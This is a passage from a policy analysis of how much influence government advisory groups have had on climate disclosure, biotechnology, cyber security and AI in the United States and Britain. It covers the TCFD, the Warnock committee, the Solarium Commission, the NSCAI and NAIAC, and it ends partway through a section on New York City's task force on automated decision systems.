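In 2015 the finance ministers and central bankers of the G20, a group of large economies, asked the Financial Stability Board to consider how climate change might affect the financial system. Mark Carney, then governor of the Bank of England, chaired the board, which coordinates national regulators. He argued that investors could not price climate risks because companies told them too little. That December the board created the Task Force on Climate-related Financial Disclosures under Michael Bloomberg, the founder of the financial data company. Its 30 or so members came from banks, insurers, pension funds, accounting firms and industrial companies, and included both people who write company reports and people who use them.

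The task force published its final recommendations in June 2017. It asked companies to make 11 voluntary disclosures, grouped under governance, strategy, risk management, and metrics and targets. These include a company's emissions and how its business would fare under different climate scenarios, including one in which warming stays at or below 2°C.

Thousands of organisations declared their support, but fewer followed the advice closely. For its last progress review, the task force checked the reports of more than 1,300 large companies. For 2022, 58% had made at least five of the 11 disclosures, up from 18% for 2020, but only 4% had made all 11. Some of that rise was not voluntary, because regulators had begun to require the disclosures.

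New Zealand passed a law on climate reporting in 2021, and Britain made disclosure compulsory for its largest companies from April 2022. The IFRS Foundation, whose accounting standards apply in most of the world, set up a board to write sustainability standards. The board's climate standard, issued in June 2023, incorporated the task force's recommendations. Companies must follow it only where a government has adopted it. The Financial Stability Board then asked the foundation to take over monitoring companies' disclosures, and the task force disbanded in October 2023 because its work was complete.

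The task force met two of Tama's three conditions for influence, a narrow mandate and a sponsor in the executive branch, but lacked the third, a crisis. Its advice was also a list of disclosures that a regulator could copy into a rule, and the companies that would have to comply had helped to write it. The result is not secure in the United States, where in March 2024 the Securities and Exchange Commission adopted a climate rule based partly on the task force's work, suspended it within weeks when opponents sued, and stopped defending it in court a year later. Better reporting is also a modest goal, since it may help investors but does not by itself reduce emissions.

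### Committees that US officials closed

In August 2017 the Trump administration let the charter of a 15-member climate committee expire. Congress requires a national assessment of climate change every four years, and the committee was advising officials on how to make it more useful to local governments and businesses. No law required the committee. Most of its members regrouped with support from New York State and Columbia University and published their recommendations in 2019. By then the group had no federal sponsor obliged to consider them.

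In February 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to look for committees to close, as part of a wider reduction in advisory groups. *Agencies Closing Science Advisory Committees* (McKenzie, 2025) reports that the federal weather and ocean agency, NOAA, and the US Geological Survey began closing committees not required by law. NASA merged five committees, including one on earth science, into one. In April the National Science Foundation closed 12, including its geosciences committee, and kept five that the law required.

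The interior secretary, Doug Burgum, closed six committees, saying they were "unnecessary and have fulfilled the purposes for which they were established". That would have been a fair description of the task force on disclosure, whose recommendations another body had taken up. But one of the six committees Burgum closed, on scientific integrity at the Geological Survey, had met only once.

The administration also created its own climate group in 2025, when the energy secretary, Chris Wright, chose five researchers known for doubting mainstream conclusions about the dangers of warming. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) cited their July report in its proposal to repeal its 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger public health. Two advocacy groups sued, arguing that Wright's group had violated FACA by meeting in secret and lacking balanced membership. Wright dissolved the group in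 September, and in January 2026 a federal judge ruled that the Energy Department had broken the law. The EPA repealed the finding the next month, mainly on legal grounds, so the report's effect on the outcome is doubtful.

### The Net-Zero Banking Alliance

The Net-Zero Banking Alliance, like the bankers' groups on derivatives, advised its own members. It began in April 2021 with 43 banks and support from the United Nations Environment Programme, and grew to more than 140 banks. Members promised to bring the emissions linked to their lending to net zero by 2050 and to set interim targets for 2030. The alliance published guidance on how to do so.

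There is little sign that membership changed what banks did. The economists Parinitha Sastry, Emil Verner and David Marques-Ibanez studied lending in the euro area and found that banks with net zero commitments had not cut lending to high-emitting sectors more than other banks had. They also found no evidence that these banks pressed their borrowers harder to cut emissions.

The alliance then became a political liability for its American members. Republican politicians accused climate alliances of breaching competition law, and the six largest US banks left between December 2024 and early January 2025. The other members relaxed the commitments in April, but HSBC, Barclays and UBS left that summer. In October 2025 the remaining banks voted to end the membership structure, and the alliance ceased operating immediately. Its guidance is still available to any bank. The task force on disclosure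 had also relied on voluntary participation at first, but governments had written its advice into law before it disbanded.

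## What have advisory groups on biotechnology and cyber security achieved?

In July 1974 eleven American biologists led by Paul Berg of Stanford University asked colleagues around the world to voluntarily postpone some experiments that joined DNA from different organisms, because nobody knew whether the altered microbes could spread disease. They also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much American medical research, to appoint a committee to write safety rules. The NIH did so that October, and the committee became known as the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee (RAC).

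### Safety rules tied to research grants

The NIH issued the committee's guidelines in June 1976. They set laboratory precautions for each kind of experiment and banned the most worrying kinds. Members of Congress introduced several bills in 1977 and 1978 to regulate the research, but none passed. The NIH made the guidelines a condition of its grants instead. An institution that receives NIH money for this research must apply them to all such work, including projects funded by others, and run a local biosafety committee. If it breaks the rules, the NIH can suspend or end its funding.

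In 1980 Martin Cline, a blood specialist at the University of California, Los Angeles, put genetically altered cells into two patients, one in Israel and one in Italy, without the university's approval. The NIH responded by withdrawing some of his grants. Companies that took no federal money could legally ignore the NIH guidelines, though many followed them voluntarily. In 1977 the city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, made the guidelines compulsory for every laboratory in the city.

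Because the NIH already controlled the research funding, it needed only 20 months to turn a new committee's advice into a working rule, and it could loosen that rule without going through Congress. The feared outbreaks did not happen, and by the early 1980s the NIH had exempted most routine experiments.

The committee then turned to gene therapy, publicly reviewing each proposed trial that would put altered genes into patients. The FDA also had to approve these trials, and in 1997 the NIH gave up its power to approve them, leaving the RAC to discuss them. Two years later Jesse Gelsinger, an 18-year-old volunteer, died in a trial at the University of Pennsylvania. The NIH responded by strengthening the committee's oversight, as Melinda Young recounts. In 2016, however, the NIH limited the committee's reviews to unusual cases, and only 1% of proposed trials then qualified, according to NIH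 (2019).

In August 2018 NIH (2018) proposed changing the committee's role, and in April 2019 it ended the reviews, saying they duplicated the FDA's work. It also closed a national database of gene transfer trials and renamed the committee the Novel and Exceptional Technology and Research Advisory Committee (NExTRAC). PRIMR, an association for people who oversee research ethics, had objected that the proposal removed the rules on the committee's membership, duties and openness from the guidelines and left them to a charter that NIH had not yet published. It also argued that gene therapy was raising harder questions, such as whether to make changes that a patient's children would inherit. About six weeks after the deadline for comments, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose genes he had edited when they were embryos.

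The NIH's case is sound for ordinary trials, which the FDA has to approve anyway. But the new committee has much less leverage, because no research project has to wait for its opinion. BioCentury's *RAC reborn as NExTRAC to advise NIH* (2019) reported that the committee would turn to broader questions about newer technologies, such as gene editing and synthetic biology. It first met that December and in 2021 published advice on gene drives, a technique for spreading a genetic change through a wild population. Following the guidelines is still a condition of NIH funding, and since June 2025 the local biosafety committees that apply them have had to publish their minutes.

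### The 14-day limit on embryo research

Britain took years to turn advice on in vitro fertilisation, in which doctors fertilise an egg outside the body, into an act of Parliament. The first baby conceived this way was born in England in 1978, but no law covered the spare embryos the technique produced. In 1982 the government appointed a committee of 16, chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock and including doctors, lawyers and a theologian, to recommend a policy.

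The Warnock committee reported in July 1984. It proposed a statutory authority to license clinics and research, and wanted Parliament to make it a crime to keep a human embryo in the laboratory for more than 14 days after fertilisation. At about day 15 a line of cells called the primitive streak appears, after which an embryo can rarely split into twins, so some people regard it as the start of an individual. The members knew that a case could be made for other stages of development too. Warnock later explained that they wanted a fixed number of days because anyone can count to 14 and a court can enforce the limit.

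Three members opposed all research on embryos, and four others opposed creating embryos for research. At first Parliament leaned towards the dissenters. In February 1985 MPs voted 238 to 66 in favour of a bill from Enoch Powell that would have banned embryo research, but it did not become law because opponents used up the time available.

Supporters of research used the delay to make their case to MPs. In 1985 the Medical Research Council and the Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists set up a voluntary authority that licensed work within the 14-day limit, so MPs could see how the proposed system worked before voting on it. Campaigners also introduced MPs to patients. The government consulted, published its plans in 1987 and gave MPs a free vote. In April 1990 they backed research by 364 to 193, and the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act became law that November. The committee's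 main proposals would have counted as failures under Tama's two-year limit. Its only quick result was a 1985 ban on commercial surrogacy agencies.

The regulator that the Act created still enforces the limit, and other countries have adopted the same one. For decades the rule barely restricted researchers, since nobody could keep an embryo alive that long in the lab. In 2016 two teams grew embryos for 12 or 13 days and stopped because of the limit. In November 2024 the regulator proposed extending the limit to 28 days, which only Parliament can do.

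### The bird flu papers

In 2004 the US government created the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity to advise on research that could also help someone cause deliberate harm. Its best-known case came in the autumn of 2011. Two NIH-funded teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, had altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which researchers use as a stand-in for people. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people with confirmed infections. Fouchier had submitted a paper to *Science* and Kawaoka one to *Nature*.

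In December the board recommended that the journals publish the general findings but leave out the methods and the exact mutations. Officials passed this on as a request. The journals held the papers while governments tried to devise a way to give the details only to people who needed them, such as vaccine researchers, but nobody could build such a system in a few weeks. In February 2012 experts convened by the World Health Organization favoured full publication.

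The board met again in March to consider revised papers and new data. Fouchier had made clear that the altered virus did not kill ferrets that caught it through the air. The members voted unanimously to let Kawaoka publish in full and 12 to 6 to let Fouchier do so, and both papers had appeared by the end of June. Michael Osterholm, a member who voted no, complained to the NIH that officials had arranged the meeting to produce that outcome. The new data are a more innocent explanation for the vote, though officials did choose who briefed the board.

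The RAC set its conditions before most of the experiments took place, when the NIH could still refuse to fund them. The government asked the biosecurity board for advice only after both teams had finished, when there was no practical way to restrict what the teams had learned. The dispute led to earlier checks. On the day the March meeting opened, the government told agencies to screen the research they funded on 15 dangerous agents and toxins, including H5N1, for types of experiment much like those the board had identified in 2007.

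The White House expanded these rules in May 2024, after further advice from the board. A year later, the day before the expanded policy was due to take effect, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it.

### Legislators as advisers on cyber security

Congress created the Cyberspace Solarium Commission in the defence act for fiscal year 2019 and asked it for a strategy to defend the United States against serious cyberattacks. The commission had a broad mandate and a congressional sponsor, and no particular crisis prompted it, so it met none of Tama's three conditions for influence.

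Four of the Cyberspace Solarium Commission's 14 commissioners were sitting members of Congress. Senator Angus King and Representative Mike Gallagher led it, and Senator Ben Sasse and Representative Jim Langevin also served. For a year the commission met nearly every Monday that Congress was in session. It published 82 recommendations in March 2020, and its staff then drafted 54 legislative proposals and sent them to the relevant committees, according to its *Legislative Proposals*. That summer King sponsored or co-sponsored 18 amendments to the next defence bill, and Langevin was involved in at least 16, as FCW (2020) reported. Congress passes a defence act every year, so it is a reliable way to pass measures that might never get a vote of their own.

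Trump vetoed the bill for unrelated reasons, and Congress overrode him on 1 January 2021. The next day the Cyberspace Solarium Commission (2021) announced that 27 of the bill's provisions came from 25 of the commission's recommendations. The most important created the post of national cyber director in the White House, whom the Senate must confirm. Another let the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the civilian cyber defence agency, issue subpoenas to identify vulnerable systems and warn their owners.

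Many of the other provisions were modest. By the commission's descriptions, 11 of the 27 ordered a study, review or report, and four more ordered a plan or strategy. One extended the commission's life, and one set up another advisory committee.

Much of this success probably came from having legislators as members, since they could propose and vote for their own advice. Their membership did not help when the advice threatened their colleagues' authority. The commission wanted each chamber to have a single committee on cyber security, but Congress has shown "no appetite" for one, according to Jiwon Ma's *2025 Annual Report on Implementation*.

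#### Five years of counting

The commission closed as a government body at the end of 2021, and its work continued as a privately funded project, CSC 2.0, at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies. The project's annual reviews track every recommendation. The table shows the percentage of the original 82 recommendations in each status category.

| Year | Implemented | Nearly implemented | On track | Little progress or serious barriers |
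|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 22.0 | 13.4 | 43.9 | 20.7 |
| 2022 | 30.5 | 28.0 | 26.8 | 14.6 |
| 2023 | 40.2 | 28.0 | 22.0 | 9.8 |
| 2024 | 47.6 | 31.7 | 12.2 | 8.5 |
| 2025 | 35.4 | 34.1 | 17.1 | 13.4 |

The reviews count a recommendation as implemented once a law, an executive order or some other definitive action has adopted it. This is closer to Tama's measure of adoption than to a check on what agencies did, but it is stricter than the commission's own count. The 22% for 2021 is 18 recommendations, fewer than the 25 the commission announced, presumably because Congress had enacted some only in part.

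In 2025 the number of recommendations implemented fell for the first time, from 39 to 29. Ma blames spending cuts, a lack of stable leadership at key agencies and changed priorities under the new administration. The White House proposed cutting CISA's budget by nearly 17% and its staff by about a third, although a House committee approved a budget cut of only 5%. In August the director of national intelligence announced the closure of a centre that combined intelligence on cyber threats and that the commission had wanted to strengthen. The office of the national cyber director remains, and the Senate confirmed its third head in August, but the director still cannot move money between agencies.

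After two years, the Solarium Commission had done about as well as commissions without a crisis usually do. By 2022 the government had fully implemented 30.5% of the commission's 82 recommendations, compared with Tama's average of 31% for such commissions. The comparison is rough because Tama counted only main proposals, and the 82 include many small ones. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies compares the commission favourably with Tama's averages, but its figure of 58% includes partly implemented recommendations, while Tama's 31% counts only full adoption.

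The foundation houses the project, so it has an interest in a flattering comparison. The 2025 review has a similar slip. The commission made 116 recommendations, including those in later papers, and the review's summary puts more than three-quarters of them in the top two categories, but its chart shows 79, or 68%.

### The biotechnology commission

Congress used much the same design for the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology (NSCEB), which it created in the defence act for fiscal 2022. Senator Todd Young chairs the commission, which includes members of both chambers and experts from industry, universities and government. It sought legislation before issuing its final report. The defence act of December 2024 included measures based on its proposals from that May, according to NSCEB's *National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology Announces FY25 NDAA Biotechnology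 Provisions* (2024).

The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology (NSCEB) argued in its final report, published in April 2025, that China was close to overtaking the United States in biotechnology. The report made 49 recommendations and asked the government to spend at least $15 billion over five years (Congressional Research Service, *National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology*). By 1 August 2026, 26 provisions reflecting 25 of the 49 recommendations had become law, according to NSCEB (2026).

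The commission counts partly enacted recommendations, so the fair comparison is with the Solarium Commission's 58%. Progress also follows the timing of the defence acts. Of the 26 provisions, 21 were law on 1 January 2026, soon after Trump signed the act for fiscal 2026. The total had reached 26 by June and was unchanged in August. In June both armed services committees put more biotechnology measures into their drafts of the next defence act, including prizes for research and a review of whether military product standards disadvantage biotechnology.

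Some of the change would probably have come without the commission. The fiscal 2026 act keeps federal contracts, grants and loans away from designated "biotechnology companies of concern", according to MassBio's *CEO Innovation Policy Update* (2025), an industry association newsletter. Members of Congress had introduced a bill to do this in January 2024, more than a year before the commission's final report. The commission also says that China is "actively running the NSCEB's playbook", but China has treated biotechnology as a strategic priority for about 20 years and more likely reached similar ideas on its own.

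The commission's legal authority expires on 31 December 2026, and it has asked each supporter to choose one action to take in 2027. Unless one of them also takes over the tally, the public will find it hard to see whether agencies keep carrying out what Congress enacted. The Solarium figures for 2025 suggest that agencies may not.

### The Cyber Safety Review Board

President Joe Biden ordered the creation of the Cyber Safety Review Board in May 2021 to investigate major cyber incidents and recommend improvements. Its members came from federal agencies and private companies. Greene (2025), in *What's Next for the Cyber Safety Review Board?*, describes it as loosely modelled on the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates air crashes. The cyber board depended on companies to cooperate, whereas the transportation board is a permanent agency that can compel witnesses to give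 evidence.

The board also did not fully control which incidents it examined. Biden's order told it to begin with the SolarWinds attack, in which Russian hackers entered federal agencies through a software supplier. The Department of Homeland Security, which housed the board, instead had it study a flaw in Log4j, a widely used piece of free software. The board's second inquiry covered a loose group of young hackers called Lapsus$. DFRLab's *Future-Proofing the Cyber Safety Review Board* (2024) raised the question of how the board should choose its cases, among other design questions, while Congress considered whether to put the board on a firmer footing.

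The board's third report, in April 2024, was about Microsoft. In the summer of 2023 hackers linked to China had read the email of more than 500 people at 22 organisations, using a stolen Microsoft signing key, which is used to prove to a server that a user is genuine. The victims included the commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, and the American ambassador to Beijing. The hackers took about 60,000 messages from the State Department alone. Microsoft could not tell the board how the hackers had obtained the key, which dated from 2016 and should no longer have worked. The board concluded that the intrusion was "preventable and should never have occurred" and that the company's security culture needed an overhaul.

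Microsoft had no legal duty to respond to the board's report, but it did so more fully than many governments do. In May 2024 it tied part of its senior executives' pay to security goals. In June its president, Brad Smith, told a House committee that the company accepted responsibility for every problem the board had identified and was acting on the 16 of its 25 recommendations that applied to Microsoft. The board was not responsible for all of these changes, because Microsoft had begun a security programme in November 2023, but the company expanded the programme after the report and cited the findings as a reason. Microsoft's customers, including the federal government, could also read the findings, which gave the company a commercial motive to respond that a ministry lacks.

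By the end of 2024 the board had begun investigating a larger case, the Salt Typhoon intrusions, in which hackers linked to China broke into American telephone companies. In January 2025, days after Trump took office, the homeland security department dismissed all the board's members in a memo that also ended membership of other advisory committees. Corporate Compliance Insights (2025) noted that the dismissal followed the board's scathing report on Microsoft and interrupted the Salt Typhoon inquiry. But members of an aviation security committee also lost their places, so a general clear-out is more likely than an attempt to stop one investigation.

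The board was vulnerable because it rested on a presidential order. In 2023 the department had asked Congress to establish it by statute and give it the power to subpoena evidence, but Congress had not done so. Four senators asked for its return in May 2025 (Sen. Mark Warner's office, *Warner, Colleagues Call on DHS to Prioritize Cybersecurity*, 2025), and in September Greene still described its future as undecided. The dismissed members had published nothing on Salt Typhoon, so the telephone companies never received the kind of public findings that had prompted Microsoft to act.

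## What have advisory groups on AI in the United States achieved?

Congress gave the biotechnology commission much the same duties as the earlier National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI). In *FY2022 National Defense Authorization Act* (2021), a commentary from the Washington think tank CNAS, Martijn Rasser called the NSCAI successful and noted that many of its recommendations had become law. The NSCAI is one of seven bodies, listed below, that American legislators and officials have set up since 2018 to advise on AI.

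| Body | Created by | Members | Latest position |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York City task force on automated decisions | City law, 2018 | About 20 | Reported November 2019 |
| National Security Commission on AI | Congress, 2018 | 15 | Closed October 2021 |
| National AI Research Resource task force | Congress, 2021 | 12 | Reported January 2023 |
| National AI Advisory Committee | Congress, 2021 | 27 at first | No meetings scheduled in July 2026 |
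| House AI task force | House leaders, 2024 | 24 | Reported December 2024 |
| AI Safety and Security Board | Homeland security secretary, 2024 | 22 | Closed March 2025 |
| California working group on frontier models | Governor, 2024 | Three leaders | Reported June 2025 |

### The commission that wrote for the defence bill

Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) in the defence act for fiscal 2019 and asked it how the United States should develop AI for national security. Leaders of congressional committees chose 12 of the 15 commissioners, and the defence and commerce secretaries chose the rest. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired the commission, and its members included executives from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. Like the Solarium Commission, the NSCAI met none of Tama's three conditions for influence.

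The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence gave Congress advice it could use at once, explaining that waiting for a final report "was not an option". It started work in the spring of 2019, published its first report that July and issued two interim reports before the final one in March 2021. In *Joint Written Testimony*, Schmidt, Work and colleagues (2021) told two House subcommittees that the commission had also drafted bills and executive orders to help the president and Congress move quickly.

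#### Who counted the results

The usual measure of the commission's success is its own announcement, shortly before it closed, that "over 19" of its recommendations had gone into the defence act for fiscal 2021 (Leishman, 2021, *National Security Commission on AI to Disband in October; Robert Work Quoted*). The act became law on 1 January 2021, two months before the final report, so all of these recommendations came from the commission's earlier work. The commission did not compare this number with the total number of recommendations it had made, so the figure is not a success rate. Some of the provisions were also weaker than the commission's advice. The commission had wanted a steering committee of senior defence and intelligence officials on emerging technology, but Congress allowed rather than required the defence secretary to set one up, according to a summary of the act by Stanford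 HAI, a university institute for AI research.

The next defence act adopted more of the AI commission's recommendations. Representatives Jim Langevin, who had served on the Solarium Commission, and Elise Stefanik got nearly a dozen amendments based on the AI commission's advice into the House Armed Services Committee's draft (Defense Daily's *Lawmakers Secure Several AI Commission Recommendations In HASC’s FY ‘22 NDAA*). Megan Lamberth of CNAS wrote that the final act included "several" recommendations, among them new funding for AI and career paths for digital specialists, but had hoped for more on recruitment and research infrastructure. A colleague regretted that Congress had barely discussed the commission's proposed academy to train technologists for government.

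Congress also required the defence secretary to report each year for two years on every recommendation that concerned the Pentagon, according to ETO AGORA's database entry *FY2022 NDAA, Section 247*. For each one, the secretary had to give a plan and timetable or justify refusing it. Any claim that the department was already doing the work, an answer British ministers often gave their climate advisers, also had to be justified. But the reports went to committees in Congress, and the requirement expired at the end of 2023. Nobody seems to have kept a public tally since then, as the Solarium Commission's successor does, so there is no sound percentage to compare with Solarium's.

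#### Money, chips and interests

The commission had the least success when it asked for large sums or powerful new bodies. It wanted the government to double non-defence spending on AI research every year until it reached $32 billion in 2026, which implied $16 billion in 2025. Actual spending in the middle of the decade was about $3 billion a year. In 2023 the commission's former director was still asking senators for the $32 billion (Bajraktari, in *Written Statement of Yll Bajraktari*). He also renewed its request for a White House council on technology competition led by the vice president. Four senators from both parties endorsed the $32 billion target in May 2024, but the government did not provide the money.

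The commission's influence on policy towards China may matter more than any provision in its count. Its final report urged the government to coordinate export controls on advanced chipmaking equipment with allies. The Commerce Department imposed sweeping controls in October 2022, and Japan and the Netherlands adopted restrictions the next year. Between the report and the American controls, Jason Matheny, one of the commissioners, worked on technology and national security at the White House. However, the first Trump administration had already pressed the Dutch government to stop sales of the most advanced chipmaking machines to China, so the commission was urging the government to extend an existing policy.

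Some commissioners had a financial interest in the subject. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, Schmidt headed the list of investors in Rebellion Defense, an AI start-up reportedly worth $1 billion. The cloud companies whose executives sat on the commission could expect to sell computing to the government. The commission's advice to spend more may still have been right, but these interests gave outsiders good reason to want to see its deliberations. It held many of its early meetings in private, until a federal court ruled in 2020 that FACA applied to it. After the commission closed in October 2021, Schmidt and its former director founded the private Special Competitive Studies Project to continue its work.

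### A national computing resource for researchers

Few universities can afford the computing power that companies use to build AI. Stanford HAI campaigned for a national research cloud to close the gap, and the AI commission took up the idea. In 2020 a House committee approved a bill to set up a task force that would write a "coordinated roadmap and implementation plan" (Executive Gov's *House Armed Services Committee Proposes $740.5B NDAA to Establish National Cloud*). The measure became law in the fiscal 2021 defence act. The task force had 12 members, four each from government, universities and private organisations.

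In January 2023 the task force proposed a National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), which would give researchers computing power, data, software and training through a single portal. The task force estimated the cost at $2.6 billion over six years. Most of that would pay for computing and data, and $55 million to $65 million a year would go to an organisation to run the system.

Congress did not provide the money. In October 2023 President Biden instead ordered the National Science Foundation (NSF) to start a pilot within 90 days. The pilot opened in January 2024, and companies such as Nvidia, Microsoft and OpenAI contributed to it. NSF counts 14 other federal agencies and 28 private partners in the project. According to Government Executive (2026), the pilot was due to expire in January 2026 but is becoming a permanent part of NSF's research infrastructure.

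In September 2026 the San Diego Supercomputer Center (2026) announced that it had won $35 million over five years to run a NAIRR operations centre with a partner in Texas. That is $7 million a year, roughly an eighth of what the task force estimated the system would cost to run. The centre will coordinate providers, operate the portal and support users (NSF), so agencies and companies must still supply the computing.

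The task force therefore produced a clear result, but on a much smaller scale than it planned. That result has outlasted most of Biden's AI policy. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, but his administration's AI Action Plan of that July recommended building up NAIRR's operations. The project cost little and suited an administration that wanted American leadership in AI. It also came from a plan that Congress had ordered during Trump's first term, so he did not have to treat it as Biden's idea. But in 2023 and 2024 Congress did not pass the bill to put NAIRR itself into law, and its sponsors introduced it again in 2025.

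The main objection to the design is also that it relies on companies. In 2021 two research groups, the AI Now Institute and Data & Society, argued that a resource built on large companies' cloud services would strengthen the firms whose dominance it was supposed to offset.

### The committee that Congress required

The law that ordered the NAIRR plan also required a standing National AI Advisory Committee (NAIAC) to advise the president. The commerce secretary appoints its members from outside government. The first 27, named in April 2022, included executives from Amazon Web Services and Nvidia as well as academics and leaders of non-profit groups. The Department of Commerce gave them three-year terms and asked for a subcommittee on the use of AI in law enforcement, which the law also required.

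The committee was busy at first. It had met 22 times by September 2024, according to NAIAC's list of meetings, *National AI Advisory Committee*. Its first annual report, in May 2023, set out 14 objectives and 24 actions for the White House. The committee also produced 18 sets of recommendations on subjects such as government purchasing and civil rights.

#### Testing the committee's list of successes

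In a later summary, NAIAC credited Biden's October 2023 executive order with putting many of its recommendations into effect, and listed eight measures. Some of these can be checked independently against GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which lists the federal AI requirements and oversight bodies that remained after Trump revoked the order. The table compares four of the eight measures with what others had asked for earlier.

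| Measure NAIAC listed | Earlier request or order | Position after Biden's order ended |
|---|---|---|
| Chief AI officers in federal agencies | NSCAI, 2021: senior AI leads across government | Still required |
| White House AI Council | NSCAI, 2021: a technology council under the vice president | Not among the ten groups GAO listed |
| Agencies' use of a federal AI risk framework | Congress, 2021: ordered the framework itself | Commerce Department must still keep the framework up to date |
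| National AI Research Resource | NSCAI and Congress, by 2021 | Becoming permanent |

The other four measures were easier immigration for AI experts, recruitment of AI specialists, international work on AI's risks, and partnerships to build AI models for science, energy and security. Schmidt and his colleagues had asked for versions of the first three in March 2021, more than a year before the NAIAC first met. The committee's list is therefore stronger evidence of agreement with the Biden administration than of influence on it. The committee may still have had some influence, since the order came about five months after its report, and a fresh endorsement may have helped officials choose among old ideas.

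The post of chief AI officer is the most durable item on the list. In April 2025 Trump's budget office kept the post, along with a council where the officers meet, in its own guidance to agencies. Two administrations with very different views on AI have therefore found it useful. The NAIAC can take some of the credit, but Congress, the NSCAI and an order from Trump's first term had moved in the same direction before it.

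#### A committee without meetings

On 28 January 2025, eight days after Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI, the National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee (NAIAC) approved a draft report for the new administration. According to the law firm Akin Gump's summary, *NIST NAIAC Issues Draft Recommendations on AI Policy Issues* (2025), the draft covered ten priority areas, and the members hoped to begin a dialogue with Trump's AI officials. They put competitiveness and innovation first among the themes linking the ten areas, which was closer to Trump's emphasis than to the committee's civil rights work the year before.

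The first members' terms ran out that spring. Later in 2025 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which manages the committee, invited nominations for new members. NIST's *National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee (NAIAC)* page now lists topics from Trump's AI Action Plan among those members may have to advise on. On 22 July 2026 NIST was still taking nominations, had no meetings scheduled and gave members' names only on request. The January 2025 meeting at which the committee voted may well have been its last.

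Legal protection has thus kept the committee in existence but has not given it any work, because the administration can take advice from people it prefers. The White House has turned to PCAST and to the Super Intelligence Force, which has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities, according to *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

### The AI Safety and Security Board

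Biden's order also told the homeland security secretary to set up a board on AI in critical infrastructure, such as power grids, airlines and water systems. In April 2024 the secretary, Alejandro Mayorkas, named 22 members. They included the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, along with civil rights leaders, academics, the governor of Maryland and the mayor of Seattle.

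In November 2024 the department published a voluntary framework it had developed with the board. The framework divides responsibility for safety among cloud providers, AI developers, infrastructure operators, civil society groups and public bodies. For example, developers should test their models for dangerous capabilities, and operators should be open about how they use AI. This could have helped a power company that buys AI from one firm and runs it on another's computers, because it sets out what to ask of each.

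In a January 2025 memo, the acting secretary of homeland security, Benjamine Huffman, ended all memberships of the department's advisory committees, including the AI board and the Cyber Safety Review Board. He described this as a way to stop the "misuse of resources" and told the dismissed members that they could apply again. The AI board had no members for a few weeks before the department closed it and seven other bodies from 7 March, according to the *Notice of Termination of Discretionary Federal Advisory Committees* (2025). The department cited Trump's February order on shrinking the bureaucracy and gave no reason specific to the board, which no statute required.

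There is no good evidence that anyone uses the framework. Companies can follow it without telling anyone, and the department closed the board before publishing any account of who had adopted it. Even proof that AI developers were complying would be weak evidence that the framework had influenced them, because several companies with seats on the board had promised the White House in July 2023, more than a year before the framework appeared, to test their models before release.

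### Eighty-nine recommendations to the House

The Republican and Democratic leaders of the House of Representatives created a task force on AI in February 2024, with 12 members from each party. Jay Obernolte, a Republican with a master's degree in AI, chaired it, and the Democrat Ted Lieu was co-chair. All 24 were members of the House, so the task force was more like a British select committee than an advisory group of outsiders. Its December 2024 report contained 66 findings and 89 recommendations.

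Many of the recommendations asked Congress to support, encourage or monitor something, which partly explains their broad support but makes it hard to say when Congress has carried one out. On the most disputed question, whether federal law should override the states' AI laws, the members described the arguments and called the issue complex but did not settle it. Five months later the House, with Obernolte's support, voted for a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws. The Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1. The bipartisan task force had studied the subject for ten months, but its report had little influence on either vote.

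Congress has passed AI measures since then, mostly through the defence act, as it did with the NSCAI's proposals. *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling* (Kraus, 2026) found that most successful federal lawmaking on AI since ChatGPT's release had taken this route. ETO, the Georgetown University project behind the AGORA database, counted 37 AI-related sections in the act for fiscal 2026. Some of these overlap with the task force's chapter on national security, but the armed services committees write AI provisions every year and would have written many of them without the task force.

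The clearest link so far between the task force and legislation is a bill sponsored by Obernolte, who led the task force's study. The bill would write the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's AI testing office, into law. The House science committee approved it in June 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The task force had backed federal work on AI standards. Legislators on the Solarium Commission also sponsored bills on subjects they had studied, but approval by one committee is an early stage.

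### States and cities

State governments have been more eager than Congress to regulate AI, and many began by forming a committee. In *Regulating AI*, Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues (2026) searched for such committees in all 50 states and found them in 31, of which 18 had published a report. The other 13 had not necessarily failed, since some may have been new. The reports gave more weight to AI's benefits than to its risks, which they often described briefly and vaguely.

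Migineishvili and colleagues also cite research finding that states with AI committees were more likely to pass consumer protection laws. The committees may have helped, but a legislature that already wants to regulate AI is also more likely to appoint one. Two well-documented cases, New York City and California, show how much an advisory group's results depend on what its sponsor lets it see and on whether lawmakers have a bill ready that could use its advice.

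#### New York City

In 2017 James Vacca, a New York City Council member, proposed requiring city agencies to publish the source code of algorithms they used to make decisions about people, such as how to assign school places or police patrols. After objections from officials and companies, the council replaced the requirement with a task force. Under Local Law 49 of 2018, the group was to recommend how the city should explain these systems to the public, check them for bias and help people the systems had harmed.

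The law defined an automated decision system so broadly that it could cover anything from software that scores families for risk of child abuse to a simple spreadsheet formula. The members, who included city officials, academics and advocates, could not agree on how to narrow the definition. Officials worried that a broad definition would create too much paperwork for agencies, while some outsiders feared that a narrow one would exclude the most harmful systems. The members needed examples to settle the argument, but the city did not give them a list of the systems it used. In April 2019 two of the academics, Julia Stoyanovich and Solon Barocas, complained publicly that the task force could not do its job without this information.

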